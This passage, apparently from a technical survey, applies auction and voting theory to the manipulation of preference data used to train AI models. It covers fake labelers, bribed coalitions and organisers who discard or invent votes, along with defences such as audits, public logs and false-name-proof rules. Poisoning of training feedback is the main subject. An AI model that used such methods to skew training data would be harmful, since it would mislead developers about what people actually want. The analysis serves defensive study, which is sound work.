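In the earlier example of 100 labelers, 73 prefer answer A and 27 prefer B. An organiser who wants B to win can invent 47 labelers who pick B, which makes the tally 74 to 73. The organiser can also discard 47 of the people who picked A, which leaves B ahead by 27 to 26. Discarding labelers requires no false identities and is easy to excuse, because organisers routinely remove careless labelers.

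Not every organiser has a reason to fake input. In ordinary RLHF, the developer usually hasn't promised that the model will follow the tally, so it can reweight the labels or add its own signal, and fake data would mostly harm its own product. The temptation is greater when a developer tells the public that their votes decided something. A vendor that charges per judgment can make money by cheating the developer, because invented judgments are cheaper to supply than real ones.

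Cheating is harder for a labeler to detect than for a bidder. Ann knows that she should never pay more than her bid, which limits how far the auctioneer can lie to her. A labeler knows only their own picks and perhaps, months later, how the finished model behaves, so almost any tally could look honest to them. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021), an experimental study of seller cheating, predicts more trouble where bidders get little feedback, aren't physically present, or deal with sellers who worry less about their reputation. Remote labelers meet the first two conditions.

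The Dutch auction's safeguard doesn't work in a preference process either. A seller in a Dutch auction avoids shill bids because the shill might win, and the seller would then lose the sale. The organiser of a preference process wants the invented participants to win, and loses nothing when they do. First-price payments don't help because labelers don't pay. The threat that bidders will quit restrains an English auctioneer, but an organiser can keep the reports of people who have already left.

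### Invented respondents in practice

Op4G and Slice were American market research firms that sold answers from panels of survey takers. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for New Hampshire, several conspirators decided in 2014 to increase revenue by fabricating data. They paid people they called "ants" a small fee to pose as genuine respondents. The *Op4G plea agreement* (2025) describes employees, relatives and friends taking surveys repeatedly, using ID numbers assigned to them as part of the scheme. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) notes that most clients were companies, but that the prosecutors' list of victims also includes universities and hospitals.

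The fraud concerned surveys, but a buyer of preference labels for AI training relies on its vendor in much the same way. The clients would have learned little by counting distinct ID numbers, because the people committing the fraud issued those numbers.

Fake human feedback has also reached AI developers' data supply, though the labelers were responsible in the best-documented case. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it catches.

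These contractors were real people with one identity each, but they could affect the data in a similar way to shills. If 30 of them put the same question to the same chatbot, the developer pays for 30 human judgments but gets 30 outputs from one model.

### Which remedies carry over

Because the organiser faces no price that would keep it in check, the useful remedies restrict what it can do or let others verify what it did. One is to commit to a rule before any data arrive. *Shill-proof rules in object allocation problems with money* (Shinozaki, 2024) gives some support for this from auction theory. It considers a seller with several identical items and buyers who each want at most one. Among rules that are shill-proof and strategyproof and meet one further technical condition, those that no other such rule beats on revenue are the ones that post prices in advance. Fake bids can't raise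 these prices because the prices don't depend on bids.

For preference input, the organiser can do the equivalent by publishing in advance how many people will take part, what will disqualify them, how their answers will count and when collection will stop. They could then no longer invent a reason to exclude people after seeing their picks, or stop collecting when B moves ahead. But these rules alone won't reveal that some participants are fake.

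A public log would let participants confirm that their reports were included unchanged, and let anyone recompute the result. Auction designers have had some success with similar tools. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) describes an earlier two-round design that uses cryptography to make an auction both strategyproof and credible if buyers' values meet certain conditions. It then studies auctions in which buyers can send messages that everyone sees. A log of preferences would expose deleted or altered reports if enough people checked their own. It wouldn't expose reports added under invented identities, because no real participant would be there to dispute them.

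Finding invented participants requires an outside auditor who can contact people independently. If 30 of 130 labelers are invented, an auditor who tries to reach ten at random has a better than 90% chance of picking at least one invented labeler. The auditor must choose the sample and check more than whether somebody answers, because Op4G's ants were real people who could have answered a phone. Disclosure rules can give auditors something to check against. In online advertising, platforms have been able to raise the minimum price after seeing the bids. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that standards issued by the Media Rating Council in January 2026 require sellers to disclose minimum prices, report them before and after each auction, and apply them identically to every buyer.

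Openness can also help participants who collude. Akbarpour and Li note that one justification for keeping an auction winner's name secret is that it gives members of a bidding ring a reason to break their agreement. If a log shows who picked what, someone who pays 30 forum members to choose B can check that each of them did.

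## Bidders acting together: rings and other coalitions

In the painting auction, Ann values the painting at 10. If Ben agrees not to bid, she pays Cara's bid of 5 instead of Ben's bid of 8. If they split the saving equally, Ann gives Ben 1.50. She then gains 3.50 instead of 2, Ben gains 1.50 instead of nothing, and the seller receives 3 less.

No other pair could have done this. If Ben and Cara formed a ring, Ann would still win and they would get nothing. If Ann and Cara formed one, Ann would still pay Ben's bid of 8. Graham and Marshall (1987) explain in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* that a ring gains only when it contains the two people who value the item most.

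### How a ring chooses its bidder and divides the gain

Ring members usually know only their own values. If Ben's share grew with the value he claimed, he would claim more than 8. Graham and Marshall describe a procedure, the pre-auction knockout, that removes this incentive.

A banker from outside the ring first pays every member the same fixed sum. Each member then gives the banker a sealed report of what the painting is worth to them. The member with the highest report bids that amount in the real auction, and the others stay out. If this bidder wins, they pay the seller's price. If the second-highest report in the ring is above that price, they also pay the banker the difference.

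With Ann and Ben in the ring, Ann pays the seller 5 and the banker 3. Her total is 8, the same as without a ring, so she has no more reason to lie to the banker than to an honest auctioneer. Her profit from joining is the fixed sum, which doesn't depend on her report. The banker sets that sum at the average top-up divided by the number of members, and so breaks even over time.

The proof assumes a single item, risk-neutral bidders, and private values drawn independently from one known distribution. It also assumes that everyone learns who won and at what price. Under these assumptions, honest reporting is a dominant strategy within the ring, and for any given reserve price each member's expected gain is higher in a larger ring. The procedure doesn't stop two members from secretly agreeing to send the banker only the higher of their two reports. According to Graham and Marshall, real rings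 contain such inner rings.

The seller can defend against a ring by raising the reserve price. In the earlier case of values spread evenly from 0 to 12, Graham and Marshall's formula gives a best reserve of about 7.56, up from 6, if the seller faces a ring of all three bidders. The painting then goes unsold a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. With evenly spread values and fewer than five bidders, a ring of everyone leaves its members worse off on average than honest bidding, once the seller has adjusted the reserve. The bidders face a prisoner's dilemma, because each still does better by joining at any given reserve.

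Graham and Marshall drew on interviews with auctioneers and ring members. One retired auctioneer recalled that in 40 years he had never attended an auction without a ring. The rings they describe invited serious competitors to join, shared their gains, and staged sham bidding among members to hide the ring from the auctioneer. Auctioneers responded by raising reserve prices and making up bids.

### Why first-price auctions are harder to rig

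Suppose instead that the winner pays their own bid. The ring profits only if Ann bids low, perhaps 5.10, just enough to beat Cara. But then Ben can bid 5.20 and win a painting worth 8 to him. He gains 2.80 and keeps any money Ann gave him beforehand. In the second-price auction, Ann could bid her full 10 and still pay only 5, so Ben would have had to pay 10 to outbid her. An English auction protects the ring in the same way, since Ann can stay in the bidding until Ben gives up.

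Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, study rings that include some but not all bidders. Their model has one item, independent private values and a seller who doesn't react to the ring. Members settle their payments before the auction, so the payments can't depend on who wins. Marshall and Marx prove that in a second-price auction the ring only has to recommend bids, which members follow willingly, while in a first-price auction no set of recommendations can stop all members but the strongest from competing.

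A first-price ring may still profit, but its strongest member must sometimes bid more than the outside competition requires, to deter other members from breaking the agreement. A second member must then bid just below that, to keep the strongest member from lowering its bid. This produces pairs of bids that are suspiciously close, even among the losers. In one US Forest Service timber sale, the winner bid $129,240, while the third- and fourth-highest bids were $46,800 and $46,480. Among 434 timber auctions from 1983 to 1992, Marshall and Marx found 43 with two bids within 1% of each other and at least 20% above the reserve. They present this as a reason to investigate, and honest explanations remain possible.

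A ring in a first-price auction can suppress all competition among its members if it can submit their bids for them and joining is profitable. This fails once members can also bid under aliases, which the ring doesn't control. False names can therefore weaken a coalition, as well as let a single bidder imitate one.

### Losing bidders who win together

In the painting auction, the ring included the rightful winner. Ausubel and Milgrom show in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that under VCG with several goods, bidders who should lose can also gain by colluding.

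Suppose Ben values goods a and b at 10 as a pair and has no use for one alone. Ann values a at 4, and Cara values b at 4. If all three bid honestly, Ben wins and pays 8. Now Ann and Cara each raise their bid to 10:

| | Best total for the others without her | What the others get with her | Price | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 (Cara's bid) | 0 | 4 |
| Cara | 10 | 10 (Ann's bid) | 0 | 4 |

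Together they outbid Ben 20 to 10, and neither pays anything. The goods' total value to their owners falls from 10 to 8, and the seller's revenue falls from 8 to zero.

The agreement needs no side payments because each of them wins something. Neither can gain by breaking it, but Ann has to trust Cara. If Ann bids 10 and Cara still bids 4, they both win, but Ann pays 10 − 4 = 6 for a good worth 4 to her. Cara pays nothing either way, so her higher bid protects only Ann. One person who wants both goods could place the same two bids under two names without having to trust anyone else.

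False names are useless under VCG when the goods are substitutes for every bidder, and the same condition defeats this trick. If Ben valued each good at 5 and the pair at 10, Ann and Cara would each pay 5 and lose 1. Ausubel and Milgrom also prove a converse for sales with one unit of each good. If the bidders' possible preferences include all those in which values add up, and at least one that violates the substitutes condition, some combination of bidders will make both tricks profitable. But the condition protects only against coalitions of losing bidders. It holds trivially in a sale of one painting, where Ann and Ben's ring still works.

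Losers can also collude over a shared decision. In the earlier choice between a cautious and a blunt assistant, Ann could win without paying by exaggerating under two names. Two real people who each value caution at 5 could do the same by agreeing to exaggerate.

### Pricing rules that resist coalitions

When Ann and Cara get both goods for nothing, the seller and Ben have reason to complain, since Ben would have paid for the pair. An outcome is in the core if no group of participants could do better by trading among themselves. A core-selecting auction sets payments so that the outcome is in the core, judged by the reported values. Ann and Cara would then have to pay at least 10 between them, because Ben offers that much, but the goods are worth only 8 to them.

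In *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* (2008), Robert Day and Paul Milgrom studied rules that choose the outcome with the highest total reported value. They proved that such a rule is core-selecting if and only if a bidder who splits into several names can never earn more than it would by bidding honestly under VCG.

Such auctions are not strategyproof. Ausubel and Milgrom restate a theorem that, when bidders' possible preferences are varied enough, VCG is the only strategyproof rule that is always efficient and charges losers nothing. Suppose Ann and Cara value their goods at 8 each, and the rule charges them 5 each to match Ben's 10. If Ann reports 3 instead of 8, they still win by 11 to 10, and she pays at most 3. If both report 3, Ben wins the pair, even though it is worth 10 to him and 16 to them. The core test doesn't stop an ordinary ring either. If Ben hides his bid for the painting,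 a price of 5 passes the test because the test uses only reported values.

In *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, Andrew Goldberg and Jason Hartline (2005) set a much stronger requirement, that no coalition should be able to raise its members' combined gain, even with side payments. In their model, each participant has a single private number, the value of being served. Essentially the only rules that meet this requirement offer each person a take-it-or-leave-it price fixed in advance, because if Ben's bid affected Ann's price, she could pay him to change his bid.

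Bidders can still gain by colluding under a posted price when goods are scarce. Suppose the seller asks 6 for the painting and flips a coin if both Ann and Ben want it. Ann would gain 4 and Ben 2, so their expected combined gain is 3. If Ben steps aside, Ann is certain to get the painting and they can share 4. To avoid this, the seller would have to decide in advance who gets an offer, without knowing who values the painting most. Goldberg and Hartline found better approximate designs by allowing a small probability that resistance to collusion fails.

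Other designs exploit what coalition members don't know about each other. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, 2000) studies a public good whose users have private, positively correlated values. A coalition of these users must give its own members a reason to report their values truthfully, which limits what it can arrange. The designer can make collusion unprofitable, but only by giving up some efficiency.

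Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim were more optimistic in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (2006). They showed that, for risk-neutral participants in a broad class of settings, the designer can do as well as if nobody colluded. The designer in effect sells the whole decision to the group, so its members can't take anything more by coordinating their reports. The result assumes that participants collude only after agreeing to take part, whereas bidding rings usually decide who will stay away. Che and Kim's *Optimal Collusion-Proof Auctions* (2009) allows for that. Under certain conditions, for example if at least one bidder belongs to no ring, the seller can still do as well as without collusion, but must sometimes refuse to sell to ring members at all. All these schemes depend on payments tailored to the designer's beliefs about participants' values, and a developer collecting preferences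 rarely has such payments or beliefs to work with.

### When the auctioneer joins the coalition

Blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum are shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a central operator. Users bid to have their transactions included in the next block, and whoever assembles the block, traditionally called a miner, does part of the auctioneer's job. A miner can ignore bids, invent them, or make a deal with a user.

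In *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, Chung and Shi (2021) proved that if a block has limited room, no fee auction that ever accepts a transaction can be both strategyproof for users and safe against a miner who colludes with just one of them. The result also covers auctions that use chance or destroy ("burn") part of the fees. It assumes that the colluders can share their gains, and that fake or inflated bids cost nothing unless the block accepts them.

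For auctions without chance, the first of the argument's two steps shows that the miner's revenue must always be zero. If a user could change the miner's revenue by changing a bid without affecting their own result, the two would agree on whichever bid paid the miner most. Revenue also can't jump at the bid where the user starts to win, because a user who values winning at just below that amount could overbid at almost no loss and share the miner's extra income. So each user's bid can be lowered to zero without changing the miner's revenue, and when all bids are zero there is no revenue.

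The second step uses the block's limited space. Suppose a bid of, say, 5 wins in some case. If we add more users who value a place at 5.01 than the block can hold, at least one of them loses. The miner can tell this user to bid 5 and then run the auction as in the original case, as if the extra users didn't exist. The user wins a place for at most 5 and the miner gives up nothing, so the pair gains.

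When blocks have room for everyone willing to pay, a posted price with all fees burnt resists every coalition of the miner and users. Ethereum's fee system works roughly like this when demand is low. Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, counted 5,840 full blocks among 256,595 in early 2024, or about 2.3%. They also extended the impossibility result to a weaker requirement, that the miner and all the users together can't gain at the protocol's expense. This extension applies to auctions that call for honest bids and give the miner no reason to cheat alone.

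*A Small Collusion is All You Need* (Gafni, 2025) shows that if a fee auction is open to collusion between a miner and any number of users, it is also open to collusion between the miner and just one or two users. The proof assumes identical places, users who each want one, and consistent tie-breaking. Designers therefore can't rely on the difficulty of organising a large group to prevent collusion.

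Two approaches avoid these limits by changing the assumptions. Chung and Shi designed an auction that works if a rejected fake bid might still cost whoever submitted it money in a later block. But to resist a miner with four accomplices, the auction accepts at most a quarter of the leading bids, chosen at random, even if cheaters bear the full possible cost. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2025) gives designs for blocks with limited space. These designs resist collusion between the miner and all users when users' values lie within a bounded range.

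These theorems don't apply directly to preference input, which usually has neither fees nor scarce places. But the second step of Chung and Shi's argument has a close parallel, because a vendor that earns the same amount whichever answer wins loses nothing by favouring a participant who offers a bribe. Chung and Shi also give a reason to worry about collusion with the organiser in particular, since users come and go and have trouble finding each other, while big miners are easy to find.

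### What holds a coalition together

Members of a coalition first have to communicate. Ann and Ben must find out which of them should bid, and their best plan can depend on an outsider's values. In auctions of US radio spectrum, bidders signaled to each other through the last three digits of bids worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Thirty forum members who want a model to prefer answer B need only the instruction to pick B.

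Side payments matter when the benefit goes to one member. Levin and Peck (2019), in *Misbehavior in Common-Value Auctions*, summarise earlier work by Preston McAfee and John McMillan on first-price rings that include every bidder. In the usual case, if members can't pay each other, their best strategy is for everyone willing to pay the reserve price to bid exactly that amount. The winner is then chosen at random, so the painting may go to Cara. With side payments, it goes to Ann and the others get a share of the gain.

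Levin and Peck's own model is closer to a group with a common goal. The item has the same unknown value to everyone, like an oil lease, and two ring members agree to share the profit. They willingly tell each other what they know and bid as agreed, at least when the other bidders don't suspect a ring. Supporters of B can cooperate even more easily, because they all get the model they helped to shape, so they have nothing to divide, and each can follow the plan by answering honestly.

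Coalitions that rely on payment also have to check who complied. In 1985 three timber companies agreed that Astoria Plywood would win a government sale and share the logs. Astoria won, but the others never got their logs. The head of Hoh River Timber, one of those companies, became the government's main witness.

*The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2009) studies rings that collect money only from a member who wins. It assumes one item, independent private values and a single auction. A ring at a second-price auction can work perfectly if the auctioneer reveals the real identities behind all registrations and names the winner, but not if bidders can secretly register extra names. A member can then claim a very high value so that the others stand aside, win under a name the ring doesn't recognise, and pay the ring nothing. In an ascending auction that shows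 which registered names are still bidding, the other members can counter this by continuing to bid until every unfamiliar name has dropped out.

Someone who pays labelers to pick B has a harder job than a ring leader. Suppose the 30 recruits prefer A. If they all comply, the trained model in the earlier example writes A 62% of the time. If one recruit takes the money but picks A anyway, the model writes A 64% of the time. The payer could hardly notice that difference in the finished model, let alone trace it to one person, so the payer needs to see each recruit's picks, which a secret ballot would prevent.

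## Votes without payments: what false names and coalitions can do

Most preference input involves no payments, so voting theory fits it best. The results in voting theory are less encouraging than those for auctions.

Majority rule works well for two options, as long as everyone has one identity. If 73 of 100 people prefer answer A and 27 prefer B, it chooses A. A supporter of B who voted for A could only hurt B, and no coalition among the 100 can gain by misreporting its members' preferences.

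A third option changes this. Suppose 45 people want a cautious assistant, 40 want a blunt one, and 15 want a playful one but would take blunt over cautious. If the option with the most votes wins, the assistant will be cautious. But if six of the 15 vote for blunt instead of playful, blunt wins by 46 to 45. None of them could do this alone, but one dishonest vote would have been enough if cautious and blunt had been tied and the tie-break favoured cautious.

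### Strategyproof voting rules

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a better counting rule can't remove this problem. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) restates their theorem. Under any rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance, at least one of three things is true: some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes, or at most two outcomes are possible.

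Gibbard then asked whether chance would help. An organiser could draw one ballot at random and choose that voter's favourite, which economists call random dictatorship, or draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Lying never helps a voter under either rule. But Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules in which either only one voter's ballot matters or only two options can win. If there are at least three options, and the rule never chooses one that everybody ranks below the same alternative, only random dictatorship remains, though some voters may be more likely than others to be drawn.

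Gibbard considered all such lotteries grossly defective as ways for a community to decide. Suppose Ann values a cautious assistant at 10, a playful one at 9 and a blunt one at 0, while Ben values the blunt one at 10, the playful one at 9 and the cautious one at 0. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each of them 5 on average. Both would be better off with the playful assistant, but the draw can't select it because neither ballot ranks it first.

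Random dictatorship is less strange for a language model than for a government, because the model varies its answers anyway. In the earlier example of 100 labelers, if the developer sets the penalty strength at 1 instead of 0.5, the trained model writes A 73% of the time. This is the same rate as if somebody drew a labeler at random for each answer and followed that person's pick. The match holds for a single pair of answers, but not in general for a reward model fitted to many pairs.

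### Why extra names are harder to stop than lies

Random dictatorship gives no protection against extra names. With 100 voters, each has a 1% chance of deciding. A voter who adds ten names holds 11 of the 110 ballots and has a 10% chance, and 98 extra names raise it to 50%. Majority rule fails more abruptly, since 47 invented supporters of B are enough to reverse the vote of 73 to 27.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out exactly which rules survive. Conitzer allows chance but requires that nobody gain from casting additional votes, that nobody do better by staying away (participation), and that the rule treat all options alike (neutrality). Every rule that meets these conditions has the following form:

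1. With some fixed probability, choose an option at random and disregard the votes.
2. Otherwise, draw two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, choose it. If they disagree, flip a fair coin between the two.

Even the version that responds most to voters, which sets the probability in the first step to zero, responds very little. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) points out that if 100 people prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only half the time. With ten options, even one that every voter ranks first wins only a fifth of the time, because the draw leaves it out the rest of the time.

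*Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) proves that nothing better is possible for two options. Suppose A and B have one vote each. The rule treats them alike, so each must win with probability 1/2. Now add a second vote for A, which could come from a new person or from A's first voter using a false name. If the second vote raised A's chance, that voter would gain from using a false name, so A's chance must stay at 1/2. The same is true of every further vote for A. A can win for certain only when B has no votes, and then one vote for A is enough.

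Coalitions gain nothing from their size under this rule, since thirty recruits who vote for B have the same influence as one. But a single dissenter can force a coin flip even when the other 99 voters all support the same option.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, show that requiring a rule to prevent gains only from exact copies of a vote doesn't help much if the rule doesn't use chance. Suppose a voter submits their ballot twice. The copy can't improve the result for that voter, or they would gain from a false name. It can't make the result worse either, or a real person with the same preferences would do better to stay away. If voters are never indifferent between options, the copy therefore changes nothing, so the outcome can depend on which rankings voters submit but not on how many voters submit each one. When one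 ballot favours A and another favours B, such a rule must still choose, so it has to favour one option in advance.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti also report an earlier theorem about votes on several yes-or-no items, which could be principles for a model. It assumes that whether a voter wants an item doesn't depend on which other items pass. If a rule is strategyproof and false-name-proof and any combination of items can pass, each item must require either one vote in favour or unanimous support. With 100 participants, a principle could therefore pass with one supporter or fail with 99, depending on its threshold. If voters can care about combinations, such as wanting either of two principles but not both, no rule can protect against duplicate votes and strategic abstention while also using only each voter's favourite combination, treating items alike and being able to produce every combination.

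### When an extra identity costs something

These results assume that extra names are free. Wagman and Conitzer consider two options and suppose that every additional vote costs $c$, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to a voter. False names never pay if each additional vote raises the chance of winning by at most $c$. The best rule uses all of that room. If A is ahead by $x_A$ votes to $x_B$, and B has at least one vote, A wins with probability

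$$\min\left\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2}+c\,(x_A-x_B)\right\}.$$

With $c$ at 0.15, a lead of one vote gives A a 65% chance of winning, a lead of two gives 80%, and a lead of four makes A certain to win. In the vote of 73 to 27, A leads by 46, so A is certain to win if $c$ is at least 0.5/46, or about 0.011. If the result is worth $100 to each voter, an extra account would have to cost at least about $1.09 for A's win to be certain. Wagman and Conitzer also proved that as the number of voters grows, the probability that this rule picks the true majority's choice approaches 1, because close results become rare. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extends the analysis to arbitrary costs.

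The cost has to be high enough to deter the participant with the most at stake. If a change in a popular model is worth $100,000 to some company and an account costs $1, $c$ is 0.00001 for that company. To deter the company, the rule could make A certain to win only when it leads by at least 50,000 votes.

Coalitions that share costs undo most of the improvement. If 73 supporters of A split the price of one extra vote, each pays only $c/73$, so the rule can let that vote raise A's chance by no more than $c/73$. For coalitions that can commit to such sharing, the best rule gives A a chance of

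$$\min\left\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2}+\sum_{k=x_B}^{x_A-1}\frac{c}{k}\right\}.$$

When $c$ is 0.15 and the vote is 73 to 27 for A, A has only about a 65% chance of winning, whereas A is certain to win under the rule for individual cheats. The problem persists in larger electorates. If $c$ is 0.1 and each voter prefers A with a probability between one third and two thirds, the rule fails to pick the majority's choice at least 40% of the time as the number of voters grows.

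Wagman and Conitzer found a best rule against cheats who act alone when there are three options, but they had to assume that voters care only about their favourite and that every option gets at least one vote. For four or more options, they offer only upper bounds and a computational method.

An organiser can also make false names less useful by checking some identities after the vote. In Conitzer and Yokoo's procedure for majority votes between two options, if the trailing option has *n* votes, the organiser asks *n* + 1 of the leading option's voters for identification. If they all respond with valid and distinct identities, the leading option wins. Otherwise, the organiser removes the names that didn't respond and starts again.

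Suppose a supporter of B adds 50 false names, so that B leads by 77 to 73. The organiser asks 74 of B's 77 voters to identify themselves. Only 27 real people cast those 77 votes, so at least 47 of the 74 don't respond. A then takes the lead, and its voters pass the check. The procedure would not stop 50 real people recruited to vote for B.

### The median and the fixed default point

Some choices lie on a scale, such as how long a model's answers should be. Suppose each participant has an ideal point and likes a result less the further it is from that point in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that people may rank the options in any order.

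Choosing the median of the reported ideal points is strategyproof. If three people want 1, 2 and 3, the median is 2. The person who wants 3 changes nothing by reporting 10, and reporting a number below 2 would only move the result further from 3. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a median to combine learned reward parameters (see the next section).

But if the person who wants 1 takes part under three names, the reports are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the median falls to 1. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) looks for rules that avoid this problem, treat all participants alike, and never give a result outside the range of reports. Only one family of rules qualifies. The designer fixes a default point $\alpha$ in advance. If there are reports on both sides of $\alpha$, the result is $\alpha$. If all the reports are on one side, the result is the report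 closest to $\alpha$.

Extra names can only widen the range of reports, which either moves the result towards $\alpha$ or leaves it unchanged. A participant who wants to move the result towards $\alpha$ can do so with a single honest report. As in Conitzer's rule, the number of people who hold a view does not affect the result.

The rule can choose a result far from what most people want. Suppose 99 people want 8, one wants 2, and the default is 5. The rule chooses 5, and the distances between the result and people's ideal points add up to 300, compared with 6 under the median. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo proved that the ratio between these totals grows in proportion to the number of voters in the worst case, even if the rule uses chance.

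Requiring false-name-proofness sacrifices less when the aim is to minimize the largest distance between anyone's ideal and the outcome. No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee that this distance is less than twice the smallest possible. Some false-name-proof rules guarantee that it is at most twice the smallest possible, so adding protection against false names doesn't worsen the worst-case guarantee.

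Under every rule in this family, no coalition can make all its members better off by misreporting. The median has this property too, even though it can be manipulated with false names. But the guarantee covers only coalitions of people who would have taken part anyway. If someone recruits two more people who want 1, the median falls to 1, as it did with the two false names.

### Quadratic voting and quadratic funding

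Unlike the rules so far, quadratic voting lets people show how strongly they feel. Each participant has a budget of credits, and casting $v$ votes on a question uses $v^2$ credits. Each further vote uses more credits than the last, so people have a reason to save their credits for the questions they care about most.

Under one name, a budget of $B$ buys $\sqrt{B}$ votes on a single question. If a participant splits it equally over $m$ names, each name buys $\sqrt{B/m}$ votes, and the total is

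$$m\sqrt{\frac{B}{m}}=\sqrt{mB}.$$

A person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes under one name, 20 by splitting the credits evenly across four names, and 100 by splitting them across 100 names. Splitting helps because each extra vote under the same name costs more than the last. It would gain nothing if every vote cost one credit. The gain is larger if the organiser gives every account its own free credits. With 100 credits per account, a person using four names can buy 40 votes.

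A coalition can do the same if its members can pass credits to each other. Ann could give 25 of her 100 credits to each of three people with no interest in the question, and the four of them could then buy 20 votes for her side.

Quadratic funding uses a similar formula to share out a sponsor's money among projects. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A single contribution of $c$ therefore brings the project $c$, with no subsidy. Split equally over $m$ names, the same contribution brings in

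$$\left(m\sqrt{\frac{c}{m}}\right)^2=mc.$$

A donor who gives $100 under one name raises $100 for the project, but the same $100 split evenly across ten names raises $1,000, of which the sponsor pays $900. A donor who also owns the project can keep that $900. Ten real people giving $10 each would raise the same amount, and the formula is meant to reward that kind of broad support. Some designs therefore discount contributions from people who tend to support the same projects. A later section examines these designs.

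### Protecting the status quo

A designer can also accept that some voters are fake and ask how likely the result is to be right anyway, as *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* does. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) offers a guarantee instead, but the designer has to know the largest share of voters that could be fake, $\sigma$, and give the status quo an advantage.

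For a single proposal, their rule requires more than $1/2+\sigma/2$ of all votes. In the worst case for safety, every fake voter supports the proposal. If exactly half of the genuine voters support it too, its share of the vote is

$$\sigma+\frac{1-\sigma}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\sigma}{2}.$$

Any larger share must include a majority of the genuine voters, so fake voters can't impose a change that most genuine voters oppose.

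The price of this protection is that fake voters can more easily block a change. If they all vote against the proposal, it needs the support of more than $1/2+\sigma/(1-\sigma)$ of the genuine voters:

| Fake share of all votes | Share of all votes a proposal must exceed | Genuine support it must exceed if all fake voters oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
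| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| One third | 67% | 100% |

Once a third of the voters are fake, they can block any change, even if every genuine voter wants it.

In the earlier example of 100 labelers, a supporter of B added 30 fake accounts, which gave A 73 votes and B 57. The fake share is 30/130, or 23%, so a proposal needs more than 80 of the 130 votes to replace the status quo. This rule keeps A in place if A is the status quo, as most of the labelers want, but it also keeps B in place if B is the status quo, although 73 of the 100 real people prefer A.

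This approach avoids Conitzer's result in two ways. It doesn't treat all options alike, and it doesn't require that false names never benefit the person using them. Somebody with enough false names could still pass or block a proposal that 52% of genuine voters support. The approach does guarantee that no proposal replaces the status quo if a majority of genuine voters rejects it.

In AI training, the status quo is often whatever the developer chose for the previous model, so the rule would give that choice an advantage over the participants' wishes. The rule also needs an existing behaviour or policy to fall back on, and there may be none when a developer asks the public about something new.

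Shahaf and colleagues extend the idea to choices among several options. An option replaces the status quo only if it beats both the status quo and every serious rival by the larger majority. When people vote on a number on a scale, the rule uses a trimmed median. If the median of all reports is above the current value, the rule discards the highest reports, up to the share that could be fake, and takes the median again. When the number of reports is even, it adds the current value as an extra report.

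Suppose the current value is 4, one voter in five could be fake, and the reports are 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. Their median is 6. Discarding the 9 and adding the current value gives 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, whose median is 5, so the value rises only to 5. Unlike the fixed-default rule of Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, this rule still depends on how many people want each value, because it only has to withstand a limited number of false names.

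To estimate $\sigma$, Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters and adding a safety margin. Too low an estimate removes the guarantee, while too high an estimate blocks more changes than necessary. The formula for a single proposal doesn't depend on the suspect voters being fake, so a designer could also count paid recruits in $\sigma$, although it's harder to check whether a sampled voter took a bribe than whether they exist.

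The guarantee also assumes that every genuine voter takes part. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, let a share $\mu$ of the whole population, including the fake voters, consist of genuine people who don't vote. If those people could hold any views, a rule can protect the status quo and still let genuine voters change it only if

$$3\sigma+2\mu<1.$$

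They proved that no rule can do better. Even with no fake voters, the condition fails once half the population abstains. If the genuine people who vote are a random sample of all genuine people, the condition becomes $3\sigma+\mu<1$, so fake votes must make up less than a third of the votes cast.

Meir and colleagues mention a public budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. Such a vote fails the stricter condition by a wide margin, and it meets the looser one only if the voters are typical of everyone else. People choose whether to click a feedback button or answer a public consultation, so a developer has little reason to assume that those who do are typical.

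## Labelers who misreport or multiply: manipulation of reward learning

Fitting a reward model amounts to holding an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if labelers compare every pair of answers equally often, and there are enough labels, the model's scores rank the answers by Borda count. This is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives.

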